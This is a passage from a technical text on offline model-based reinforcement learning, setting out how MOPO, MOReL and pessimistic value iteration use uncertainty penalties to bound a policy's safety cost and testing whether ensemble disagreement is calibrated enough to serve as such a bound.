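Correcting the variance does not help if the posterior concentrates on the wrong cost. With the earlier model that ignored icy roads, a uniform prior and ten million episodes give practically the same bound as before, which is a tenth of the true cost. The posterior gives almost no probability to costs as high as the true one.

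## Uncertainty penalties and the premise that makes them bounds

A wrong model makes both a posterior and a bootstrap misleading, because neither accounts for errors that all the fitted models share. An uncertainty penalty explicitly accounts for such errors. The analyst simulates the target policy in the model and adds a penalty to the cost of every step at which the model may be wrong. If the penalties are large enough, the total is an upper bound on the true cost value, even if the model is biased.

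### How one-step errors add up

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the identity behind this idea for rewards, and it works the same way for costs. Let T(s,a) be the real distribution of the next state and T̂(s,a) the model's. Let V(s) be the true expected cost from state s onwards under the target policy. Assume for now that the analyst knows the cost of each state-action pair.

Imagine an episode in which the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates the rest, and let W_j be its expected cost. Then W_0 is the true cost value J_C(π), and W_j approaches the modelled cost Ĵ_C(π) as j grows. The total error is therefore a sum of small changes:

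Ĵ_C(π) − J_C(π) = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + (W_3 − W_2) + …

W_j and W_{j+1} differ in a single transition, the one out of state s_j. Both episodes reach s_j through the model, and both continue in the real environment afterwards, where the expected remaining cost is V. The difference is thus γ^{j+1} times the average of

g(s,a) = E_{s′∼T̂(s,a)}[ V(s′) ] − E_{s′∼T(s,a)}[ V(s′) ],

which is the model's error in predicting future cost over one step. Adding up the differences gives

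Ĵ_C(π) − J_C(π) = γ Σ_t γ^t Ê[ g(s_t,a_t) ],

where Ê is an average over the model's own rollouts. This equation is exact. If a function u satisfies u(s,a) ≥ |g(s,a)| wherever those rollouts go, it follows that

J_C(π) ≤ Ĵ_C(π) + γ Σ_t γ^t Ê[ u(s_t,a_t) ].

The analyst can compute the right-hand side by simulation, because the rollouts come from the model rather than the unknown environment. If the costs have to be learned too, as in the rare-cost example, the penalty must also cover the error in the predicted cost of each step.

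The derivation doesn't use probability, so any confidence level has to come from u. If u is large enough for every state-action pair at once in 95% of repeated logs, the bound has a coverage rate of at least 95%. This is a strong condition, and with 1,000 pairs, a simple way to meet it is to let each pair's penalty be too small in at most 0.005% of logs.

### An error of 1% at every step

The function g depends on V, which nobody knows. A common way around this is to measure how far apart the two distributions are and assume the worst about V. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, so it is 0.01 if the model misplaces 1% of the probability. When each step costs between 0 and c_max, V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), and therefore

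|g(s,a)| ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) × (total-variation distance).

If c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible cost value is 100. A distance of 0.01 everywhere allows a one-step error of 100 × 0.01 = 1. The discounted sum multiplies this by 0.99 × 100, which gives a margin of 99. The bound is therefore at least 99, even though the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step and the policy's cost can't exceed 100.

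To bring the margin down to 5, the distance would have to be about 0.0005. Even when a state-action pair has only two equally likely next states, estimating their probabilities that precisely takes about a million logged transitions from that pair. The margin is so sensitive to error because it grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is large when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.9, the same 1% error gives a margin of 0.9 when the largest possible cost is 10.

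Errors comparable to the worst case are plausible. For example, a machine might run at no cost but have a 1% chance per step of breaking, after which every step costs 1. A model that omits the breakage has a distance of 0.01 and a modelled cost of 0, while the true cost is 49.7. The margin of 99 is then about twice what is needed. It is much too large when the states that the model confuses have similar future costs. If those costs differ by at most 2, each one-step error is at most 0.02, and a margin of 1.98 is enough. But to use this smaller margin, the analyst has to know that the costs differ by at most 2, and the log does not determine V.

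The trajectory-level cap of Hanna and colleagues is loose for a similar reason. The one-step version has the advantage that u can be small where data are plentiful and large elsewhere, so a policy that stays in data-rich regions gets a smaller margin.

### Penalising the reward

MOPO, which stands for model-based offline policy optimisation, uses the bound to train a policy. It replaces the reward in the model with

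r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λe(s,a),

where e(s,a) is an upper limit on the distance between T̂(s,a) and T(s,a), and λ converts that distance into reward. Yu and colleagues call such an e an admissible error estimator. They prove that if e is admissible and λ is γ times the conversion factor, then every policy's return under r̃ is at most its true return. With total-variation distance, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99.

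The policy with the highest penalised return is also guaranteed a true return at least as high as any other policy's true return minus twice that other policy's expected total penalty. Since the model should be fairly accurate along the behaviour policy's trajectories, the chosen policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

Yu and colleagues also give a version that uses distances between states. If the dynamics and the model are deterministic and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the one-step error is at most L times the distance between the predicted and real next states. For example, if a robot's future cost changes by at most 2 per metre and the model is off by one centimetre per step, the one-step error is at most 0.02 and the total margin is 1.98. Yu and colleagues consider the assumption about V generally impossible to verify. It is especially doubtful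 for safety costs, which can jump because moving one centimetre may make a robot fall off a ledge.

### Sending unknown situations to a worst-case state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a graded penalty. A state-action pair is known if the analyst can guarantee that the model's total-variation distance there is at most α, and unknown otherwise. In the modified model, an unknown pair leads to HALT, an artificial state that the policy can never leave and that gives a large negative reward at every step.

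For a safety cost, HALT must have a cost of c_max per step. This extends the cautious default for unseen actions to whole regions of the state space. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, a policy that always meets its first unknown state-action pair at step 100 gets an extra cost of about 36, which alone exceeds a limit of 25. If only 5% of its episodes meet one at that step and the rest never do, the extra cost is 1.8.

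HALT protects against unknown pairs, but known pairs receive no penalty, although the model may still be wrong by α there. The theorem in *MOReL* therefore makes the modified model's value a lower bound on the true return only up to a slack of

2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the starting states, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the slack is 198, and values can range from −100 to 100. So it again uses up 99% of the range. An analyst who wants a true bound on cost has to add the corresponding slack to the modelled cost or collect enough data to make α tiny.

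### A penalty with a stated confidence level

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a construction in which the penalty has a proof behind it. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a penalty from each estimated value while working backwards from the end of an episode. (Learners that can explore add the same kind of quantity, to encourage visits to unfamiliar actions.) For the cost of a fixed target policy, the penalty is added:

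Q̂_h(s,a) = ĉ_h(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′|s,a) V̂_{h+1}(s′) + Γ_h(s,a).

Here ĉ_h and P̂_h are the estimated cost and transition probabilities at step h, and V̂_h averages Q̂_h over the target policy's actions. The analyst caps Q̂_h at the largest cost that can still occur.

The premise is that Γ is what Jin and colleagues call a ξ-uncertainty quantifier. With probability at least 1 − ξ, Γ_h(s,a) must be at least as large as the error in the estimated mean of the sum of this step's cost and V̂_{h+1}, for every state, action and step simultaneously. The upper bound then follows by induction. No cost remains after the last step, so V̂_{H+1} = 0 is correct. If V̂_{h+1} is at least the true remaining cost in every state, adding Γ_h ensures that the same holds for V̂_h. The average of V̂_1 over the starting states is therefore an upper bound on J_C(π) with confidence 1 − ξ.

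MOPO's penalty has to allow for the unknown function V, but Γ only has to cover the error for a function the analyst has already computed, V̂_{h+1}. But because V̂_{h+1} depends on the log, the proof has to account for errors that are not independent of the function being averaged.

Jin and colleagues prove that a specific penalty meets the premise when costs and transition probabilities are linear in known features. In a table, where each state-action pair has its own feature, their formula reduces to

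Γ_h(s,a) = β/√(N_h(s,a) + 1),

where N_h(s,a) is the number of logged trajectories that visit the pair at step h. The theorem sets β to an unspecified constant times dH√(log(2dHK/ξ)), for d pairs, H steps and K trajectories. With 20 pairs, 10 steps, 1,000 trajectories and ξ = 0.05, β is about 800 times that constant. If the constant were 1, a pair with all 1,000 visits would still get a penalty of 25, more than the 10 that an episode can cost.

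For a fixed policy, an analyst can get a usable version from Hoeffding's inequality. Divide the trajectories into H groups and use a separate group for each step, so that V̂_{h+1} is independent of the data that it is averaged over. If each step costs at most 1, the premise holds with

Γ_h(s,a) = (H − h + 1) √( log(dH/ξ) / (2N_h(s,a)) ),

where N_h now counts visits within the group for step h. In the same problem with 20 pairs and 10 steps, 10,000 visits to each pair at each step give a total margin of 1.1 on a maximum cost of 10. That is informative, but it takes at least two million trajectories.

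The count-based penalty stays positive even when no cost has occurred. In the rare-cost example with ten harmless uses of B, only the error for B matters, and the penalty is √(log(20)/20) = 0.39. The upper bound is then 0.39, which is looser than the exact 0.259 but still above the true cost of 0.05. If B is missing from the data, N is 0 and the cap sets its cost to 1.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* calls such Hoeffding-style penalties overly pessimistic because they scale with the largest possible remaining cost. Bernstein-style penalties scale with the estimated standard deviation instead. With 1,000 uses of B, 5% of them costly, the standard empirical Bernstein inequality gives a penalty of 0.027, compared with 0.039 for Hoeffding. But with ten uses, all harmless, the Bernstein penalty is 0.96, because it includes an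 extra term to account for costs that don't appear in the sample.

The proof by Jin and colleagues allows the behaviour policy to change over time and to leave some actions untried, since rarely visited state-action pairs get large penalties. But it requires each logged outcome to depend only on the recorded state and action, which would not hold for the delivery robots with unrecorded loose wheels. Outside the tabular case, the environment must also be linear in the chosen features.

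### What the penalty measures in practice

MOPO's experiments use neural networks, for which nobody has an admissible error estimator. Each network in an ensemble predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and the penalty is λ times the largest standard deviation any network predicts. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator lacks theoretical guarantees, and they treat λ as a user-chosen setting. On standard benchmark logs, they mostly tried λ values of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one or five steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance.

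The bound doesn't carry over to this procedure, for several reasons. A predicted standard deviation has the units of the state, so expressing positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 100, whereas total-variation distance has no units. The rollouts are short and start from logged states, so a learned value function has to estimate the remaining cost, and the penalty doesn't account for that function's errors. Choosing λ to give the highest return also doesn't ensure 95% coverage, and a smaller λ may well raise the return by letting the policy go where the bound fails.

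A NeurIPS reviewer of MOPO objected that the penalty measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. A predicted standard deviation describes aleatoric uncertainty (randomness), which averages out in an expected return, whereas the bound depends on epistemic uncertainty (lack of data). The benchmark simulators are deterministic, so their true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The reviewer concluded that either something other than the theory explained MOPO's success or the benchmarks were a poor test. The reviewer also called the bound very loose because λ is far larger than the largest reward.

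Yu and colleagues had designed the penalty to capture both kinds of uncertainty, using an ensemble for the epistemic part and predicted variances for the aleatoric part. Their main defence is that it worked. They compared several penalties by the return of the resulting policy, averaged over six training runs:

| Penalty | Running, mixed log | Walking, mixed log | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
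| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

The logs in the first two columns come from early in the training of a policy for the same task. In the last two, the logs are of a simulated robot running straight ahead, and the new policy has to jump or turn, which takes it away from the data. The penalty made a very large difference on these jumping and turning tasks, and the predicted standard deviation worked better than disagreement. For running on the mixed log, leaving out the penalty did not change the average return, but results varied more between runs.

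These returns show that a penalty can stop a learner from exploiting an inaccurate model, but they are poor evidence about the size of the model's errors. In the jumping task, penalising the true prediction error gave a slightly lower return than the heuristic did, so a high return can't establish that the heuristic is an upper bound on the error.

A predicted standard deviation helps even in a deterministic simulator, plausibly because a network that fits the dynamics badly tends to model its own errors as noise. The predicted spread then rises where the fit is poor, as happened in the artificial-curve experiment of Jiménez and colleagues. The spread only reflects errors that show up in the log. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a crash and the log contains no crash, the network can fit the log perfectly and predict a tiny spread. The spread is large, however, for a coin flip whose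 probabilities the model has learned exactly, even though the model has no error there.

After Yu and colleagues replied, one reviewer still considered the weak link between theory and experiments the paper's main weakness, and another still saw a large gap between theory and practice. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning (2021)* later found that penalties of this type identify errors in the dynamics fairly well, and better than they identify distance from the logged data. However, a penalty that identifies errors well can still be too small to serve as a bound.

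MOReL's practical version has a similar gap. It trains four networks and treats a pair as known if their predictions differ by less than a user-tuned threshold, but this threshold does not guarantee any particular α. Kidambi and colleagues did compare the pessimistic value with the true one. During training, the value in the modified model tracked the real return closely and never substantially exceeded it. This is more direct evidence for a bound than a high return is, but the results are averages over five random seeds. Even if each seed had used a fresh log, a bound that fails with 20% probability would hold for all five about a third of the time.

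### Penalties on reward and penalties on cost

MOPO and MOReL have a single objective, the reward. In a problem with a separate safety cost, an analyst might keep MOPO's penalised reward and add the constraint Ĵ_C(π) ≤ b. The penalty then discourages uncertain behaviour, but the constraint still uses the model's uncorrected cost estimate.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a familiar road with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or an unfamiliar shortcut with a modelled reward of 30. The shortcut's predicted cost is 20, but its true cost is 34, and the cost limit is 25. A reward penalty of 15 lowers the shortcut's reward to 15, which still beats the road's 10, and the predicted cost is within the limit, so the optimiser chooses the shortcut and violates the constraint. A penalty above 20 would have prevented this. But if the company doubles the payment for every delivery, the rewards become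 60 for the shortcut and 20 for the road, and the penalty has to exceed 40. The penalty needed to prevent the violation therefore depends on the reward scale, which is unrelated to the error in the cost estimate.

Reversing the signs in MOPO's argument gives the correction for costs. The analyst replaces the cost of each simulated step with

c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + γu(s,a)

and requires the expected discounted sum of c̃ to stay within b. If u bounds the one-step errors in predicted future cost, every policy that passes has a true cost of at most b. In the example, a valid u adds at least 14 to the shortcut's modelled cost, so the shortcut fails whatever its reward. The sign needs attention when an analyst reuses software written for rewards. Subtracting the penalty from the cost, as MOPO does with the reward, would turn the upper bound into a lower one.

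The reward and the cost need separate penalties because the same prediction error can affect their estimates by different amounts. For example, a model that leaves out a patch of ice may predict the delivery time almost perfectly but the collision risk very badly.

Many constrained learners combine reward and cost into r − μc and raise the multiplier μ as long as the estimated cost exceeds the limit. With the penalised cost, this becomes r − μ(c + γu). For a fixed μ, that is the same as penalising the reward by μγu. But when only the reward is penalised, μ stops rising once the uncorrected cost estimate reaches the limit, whereas penalising the cost makes μ rise until the upper bound is within the limit.

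The penalty on cost also excludes some safe policies. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy's total penalty is 5. The modelled cost can exceed the true cost by up to 5, and the penalty adds another 5, so the policy is certain to pass only if its true cost is at most 15. With the margin of 99 from the worst-case calculation, no policy passes. An analyst would then be tempted to shrink the coefficient until some policy passes, but the bound would lose its guarantee.

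### What recent methods assume

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the same unproven step. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work (2025)* adapts MOPO for real robots. It subtracts a penalty for epistemic uncertainty from the reward, and the penalty's strength λ is again a tuning parameter. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments (2026)* describes a version that measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation in the ensemble. According to the paper, the method should in theory produce only safe improvements if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and λ is properly tuned, but in practice it often fails to match expert performance even when the log contains expert behaviour.

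*Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* says that MOPO-style methods typically measure epistemic uncertainty through ensemble disagreement, although the original MOPO used predicted standard deviations. To check the premise for a given system, a reader therefore has to find out which of the two the software computes.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the premise that the penalty bounds the one-step error, assuming it only in a low-energy region rather than everywhere. The model gives each possible next state an energy, a number that is low for transitions resembling the logged data. The simulated rollout ends when even the most plausible next state has an energy above a threshold. Otherwise, the method lowers the estimated value by a coefficient times the spread among five models' predictions of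 future value. The narrower premise makes sense because ensembles are least trustworthy far from the data.

The remaining assumption is unproven. Fang and colleagues tuned the coefficient (from 0.5 to 2.5) and the energy threshold (from −10 to 5) for each task. They found a correlation of 0.79 between energy and prediction error on one test set, which included samples with added noise. That supports using energy to decide when to stop a rollout, but the assumption is about the spread among the models, not energy. A correlation also couldn't establish a bound, because dividing a penalty by ten leaves its correlation with the error unchanged.

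In an ablation on three tasks, both parts improved performance. Removing the penalty lowered the normalised returns from 107, 93 and 77 to 69, 66 and 55, and removing the cut-off lowered them to 94, 90 and 74. As with MOPO, these results are returns. The paper's theorem bounds how much return the learned policy loses compared with the best policy, but it does not give a confidence level for the estimated value.

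Using the method for a safety cost would also require changing the cut-off. When a rollout ends, the method counts all later rewards as 0, which is pessimistic if rewards are never negative, but optimistic for costs. Suppose the target policy costs 0.3 per step, so that its cost value with γ = 0.99 is 30, and the rollout leaves the low-energy region after 50 steps. If all later costs count as 0, the modelled cost is 11.8, and the policy meets a limit of 25. Assigning the maximum cost of 1 per step after the cut-off, as a cost version of MOReL would, gives 72. The ensemble penalty, like other measures of spread, is also 0 if none of the five models predicts any future cost.

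## Whether ensemble disagreement can serve as a calibrated bound

The proof behind an uncertainty penalty requires an upper limit on the model's error. Researchers replace that limit with the disagreement among several models trained on the same log. Disagreement could still support a valid bound if it were calibrated, meaning that the true error stays within a given multiple of it as often as claimed. If errors are normally distributed, 68% of them should be smaller than one standard deviation. In most published tests, disagreement was larger where the model was more wrong, but it was far too small to be calibrated in the most direct test of its size.

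### Measures of disagreement

Suppose each of K neural networks predicts the next value of a state variable, such as a vehicle's speed, as a normal distribution. Network i predicts a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i, and μ̄ is the average of the means. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues) compares several ways of turning such predictions into a single number. The table shows three of them for one state variable, with values for five networks that each predict a standard deviation of 0.5.

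| Measure | Formula | Means 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Means 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | max_i σ_i² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest pairwise difference | max_{i,j} (μ_i − μ_j) | 0 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the mixture | √( (1/K) Σ_i (σ_i² + μ_i²) − μ̄² ) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The largest predicted variance is the same whether or not the networks' mean predictions agree, so it does not really measure disagreement. MOPO uses its square root, and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses that square root as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. MOReL uses the largest difference between any two networks' mean predictions, which ignores the predicted noise. The mixture's variance includes both noise and disagreement, because it is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means (here 0.25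 + 2).

The largest pairwise difference also depends on the number of networks. If the networks' means are normally distributed, this difference averages 2.3 standard deviations for five networks and 3.1 for ten, so a penalty coefficient chosen for five networks is too large for ten. Lu and colleagues found that the mixture's standard deviation and variance changed least as they added networks.

All of these formulas use only the models' own predictions, so they can reflect the true error only indirectly. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the range of the predicted rewards, states the necessary assumption that models tend to disagree about transitions on which the data contain little information and to agree about the others.

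### Errors that the members share

In *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl describe true bootstrap ensembles, in which each member starts from random weights and trains on its own resample of the log. Many ensembles skip the resampling, so their members differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they process the data. Their disagreement then measures how much the result depends on the training run, not how much it would change with a different log.

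Linear regression shows how much ensemble disagreement can differ from sampling error. If the log determines a unique best line, training leads to that line from any starting point. Models that differ only in their starting points therefore have zero disagreement whether the log has 20 observations or 20 million, even though bootstrap refits on the smaller log would differ clearly. Neural networks can fit the same log in many ways, so random starts make them disagree, especially where data are sparse, but nothing ensures that the amount of disagreement matches the sampling error.

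Resampling doesn't reveal errors that all members share. Suppose each network's error has a standard deviation of 1 across situations, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.9. The networks then differ from one another with a standard deviation of about √(1 − 0.9) = 0.32, while the error of a five-network average has a standard deviation of √(0.9 + 0.1/5) = 0.96. Only about a quarter of the average's errors are smaller than one standard deviation of the disagreement, instead of the 68% expected if the disagreement were calibrated. Adding networks barely helps, because the standard deviation of the average's error never falls below √0.9 = 0.95.

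Such correlations are likely when the networks share the same log, architecture and training method. Disagreement also cannot reflect approximation error, Benechehab and colleagues' term for the mismatch between the model class and the truth, because every member repeats it.

Many ensembles share most of their weights to save computation. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that networks with a common trunk and separate output heads often lack diversity. In their design, each member has its own small adjustments to a shared set of weights. They claim this captures uncertainty as well as separate networks do, but their main evidence is the returns of the trained policies, as with MOPO.

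### Correlation with error is not calibration

To guide training, ensemble disagreement only has to rank situations roughly correctly by model error. The learner then avoids the situations with the largest errors, and the user can find a suitable penalty coefficient by trial and error. To certify an upper bound on policy cost, the disagreement must also correspond to the actual size of the error.

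Suppose a model understates the costs of five policies by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the ensemble's standard deviations for them are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The rank and linear correlations between disagreement and error are both 1, but an upper bound of the estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations is too low for all five policies. If the same pattern holds in every repeated log, the bound's coverage rate is zero. Adding 10 to every estimate would cover all five costs, although a constant margin does not rank the errors.

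Multiplying the standard deviations by 100 would also correct the bound, but an analyst needs to know some true errors to find that factor and cannot derive it from a correlation coefficient, however high.

### How many models a 95% bound would need

Nguyen and colleagues train policies on the lowest of their members' reward estimates. The equivalent for a safety cost is to use the highest of the members' cost values as an upper bound. The coverage rate of this bound is easy to compute if the truth is exchangeable with the K members, which means that it behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 values is then equally likely to be the highest. The truth exceeds all K members with probability 1/(K + 1), so the bound has a coverage rate of

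K/(K + 1).

With five models this is 83%, and with seven it is 88%. It takes 19 models to reach 95%.

Ideal bootstrap refits come close to meeting this assumption. If the cost estimate is unbiased and normally distributed, the refits vary around it with the same standard deviation as it varies around the true cost. But if random starting weights produce only half as much variation, the highest of five models' estimates is at least the true cost about 71% of the time. With a tenth of the variation, the rate is 55%, hardly better than the 50% for the unbiased estimate alone.

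A shared bias lowers coverage even more. If the members have the right scatter but are all centred two standard errors too low, the highest of five covers the truth only about 24% of the time, and the highest of 19 only about 44%. More members would raise coverage further, but the number needed to reach a given rate depends on the unknown bias.

### How disagreement adds up over an episode

The spread of a policy's total cost also depends on how the analyst combines the models during a simulation. Suppose each member mispredicts the cost of every step by its own constant amount, and these amounts have a standard deviation of s across the members. If a simulated 100-step episode uses the same member throughout, the error is the same at every step, so the totals have a standard deviation of 100s. If the simulator draws a member at random for each step, the errors partly cancel and the standard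 deviation is only √100 × s = 10s.

With s = 0.05 and an average total of 20, the standard deviation is 5 if each episode keeps one member and 0.5 if it doesn't. The upper bounds are then 28.2 and 20.8, so whether the policy meets a cost limit of 25 depends on how the simulator chooses members. If the analyst averages 10,000 episodes with freshly drawn members, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.005, and the bound nearly equals the estimate.

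Many methods draw a new ensemble member for each simulated transition. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* picks one of five networks at random each time, because this variety makes it harder for a policy to exploit any single network's errors. For a bound, the analyst should instead compute the policy's cost separately under each member and look at the spread. This gives the right answer even if each member's errors are independent from step to step, because they then cancel out within that member's own episodes.

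Ensembles of fitted Q functions involve the same choice. If each member computes its regression targets from its own earlier estimates, errors that add a constant spread s at each step accumulate to a spread of 100 × s over 100 steps. If all members use the ensemble's average as their target, they can disagree only about the latest step, and the final spread is s. Nguyen and colleagues describe a widely used method that shares the target in this way and makes up for the missing spread by applying a penalty at every step. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argued for independent targets in *Why So Pessimistic?*.

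### Early tests against true model error

In 2021, Lu and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicts a model's error. They trained models on logs from two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops. In one test, they applied the models to logs that other policies had produced. In another, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty and picked five whose returns the models greatly overestimated. They then replayed these policies' model-generated transitions in the robot simulator and measured the errors. The table gives the average rank correlations between disagreement and squared error.

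| Measure | Running, other logs | Running, exploited model | Hopping, other logs | Hopping, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the mixture | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For the running robot, the correlations were clearly lower for policies that exploited the model's errors, where a reliable warning matters most. The linear correlations for exploited models were lower still, between 0.42 and 0.55. Two other measures, which compare the networks' likelihoods or whole distributions, had rank correlations close to zero for the running robot's exploited models.

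Lu and colleagues also used the measures to flag the largest errors. For the worst 1% of transitions, the mixture's standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25, meaning that about one in four flagged transitions, averaged over thresholds, was among the worst 1%. This result is much better than chance, but it does not bound the errors of unflagged transitions.

Benechehab and colleagues questioned whether an ensemble is necessary. They used a single autoregressive network, which predicts the state variables one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones. This helps when the variables constrain one another. For example, simulators often record an angle as a sine and a cosine, and predicting the two independently can produce pairs that match no angle. Benechehab and colleagues report that using the network's predicted variance as MOPO's penalty gave better returns than using ensembles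 on standard benchmark logs.

They attribute much of this to good calibration of single-step predictions. Calibration is more relevant to a bound than correlation is, but they assess it on logged data, not under a new policy. Their experiments also follow the common practice of allowing some evaluation in the real environment during development, which is not an option for an operator who needs a certificate before the first deployment.

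Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SUMO*, measure uncertainty without comparing models. They join the state, the action and the predicted next state into one long vector x, search the log for the most similar transition x′ and compute

u = log( ‖x − x′‖ + 1 ).

They tested this measure on 15 benchmark logs, with 10,000 simulated transitions for each. Its rank correlation with the true error ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. On 11 of the logs, that correlation was higher than those of both the largest predicted variance and the largest pairwise difference. However, the comparison left out the mixture's standard deviation, which had done best in tests by Lu and colleagues.

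Like disagreement, distance from the data fails to detect rare costs. In the earlier example with ten harmless uses of action B, a simulated harmless use matches a logged one exactly, so the distance is zero even though B has a 5% chance of causing a cost. The distance is also measured in units of the state, so it needs a conversion factor before it can be added to a cost. Qiao and colleagues report correlations and returns, which don't provide that factor.

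### A walking robot and other recent tests

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), an early version of the paper that adapted MOPO for real robots, models a four-legged robot using five output heads on a shared recurrent network. It reports that disagreement among the heads "closely follows the trend of the prediction error" as the simulation continues, and recommends disagreement as a measure of how much to trust the model. Policies trained with a penalty coefficient λ of 0.5 or less earned high rewards in the model but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics, while those trained with λ of 2 or more were too cautious. A value in between worked well, but the researchers needed the real dynamics to find it.

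In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the released model and code. After 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, which supports the original claim about the trend. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the disagreement, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. This real system therefore comes close to the hypothetical case of high correlation with almost no coverage.

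Singh identified several causes. Even after a single step, when no error has accumulated, only 16% of the errors were within one standard deviation. The five members share 89% of their parameters, so their predictions can differ only in how they process the shared network's output. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all members at every step, so their disagreement reflects only the latest step, while the error in the average accumulates. Singh changed the simulation so that each member continued from its own predictions, and trained new models for comparison.

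| Model | Source of each member's input | Errors within one standard deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Average prediction | 4.6% |
| Released model | Own predictions | 33% |
| New models with five heads on a shared trunk | Own predictions | 42% |
| New ensembles of three separate networks | Own predictions | 48% |
| Perfectly calibrated normal distribution | – | 68% |

Letting each member follow its own predictions made the largest difference, as expected from the calculation with 100s and 10s. Using separate networks gave a smaller further improvement, but they also had more parameters in total, so their independence may not explain all of it. Even these ensembles were too confident.

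The standard deviations that the individual networks predicted were much worse. After one step, they were about 1,800 times smaller than the error. Singh traced this to the training loss, which draws a random prediction from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and squares its distance from the observed value y. On average, this equals

(μ − y)² + σ²,

so training pushes σ towards zero regardless of the actual noise. This defect is specific to the loss in the code, and the usual likelihood loss does not have it. The robot's penalty did not use these standard deviations, but a MOPO-style penalty computed from them would have been close to zero.

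The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, and it covers one robot, one gait and ten episodes of 20 seconds each. Nobody has recorded whether the released model was trained on those episodes. If it was, calibration at 100 steps is probably worse than reported, because Singh's own models looked better calibrated at that length on their training data than on new episodes. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for other systems, but shared networks and averaged predictions are common enough for the causes to matter elsewhere.

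Away from the training data, ensemble disagreement can fail even to rank errors correctly, so testing it only on familiar behaviour can make it look more reliable than it is. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied five networks that predict learned image features of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

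Vakalis also tried to improve the ranking by giving equal weight to disagreement and distance from the data. This helped slightly on the original models but made the ranking slightly worse on two other types of model, where disagreement alone had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 and distance alone had 0.52 and 0.14. Neither measure is reliably better, since Qiao and colleagues found that distance did better than disagreement, perhaps because they measured distance in the robot's physical state and not in learned features.

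Disagreement among an ensemble's models can decrease during a simulation while the physical error increases, according to Vakalis's summary of research by Berger and colleagues. In that case, a bound based on disagreement gets tighter when it should get looser. *Biased Dreams* (2026) explains that researchers usually interpret agreement among such models as evidence that they reflect the true dynamics.

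### Recalibration on held-out data

If ensemble disagreement has the wrong scale, an analyst can correct it by comparing it with known errors. Singh cites two earlier examples, by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) for regression in general and by Malik and colleagues (2019) for dynamics models in reinforcement learning. The analyst checks how often the model's stated limits hold on data it has not seen. For example, if the 95% limits hold only 80% of the time and the 99.5% limits hold 95% of the time, the analyst uses the 99.5% limits whenever a 95% limit is needed.

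Split conformal prediction turns this idea into a procedure with a finite-sample guarantee. It computes an upper bound on the total cost of an episode as follows.

1. Set aside n episodes that play no part in training the models.
2. For each of them, subtract the predicted cost from the actual cost and divide the result by the disagreement. This gives n scores.
3. Sort the scores and pick the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
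4. For a new episode, use the predicted cost plus q times the disagreement as the limit.

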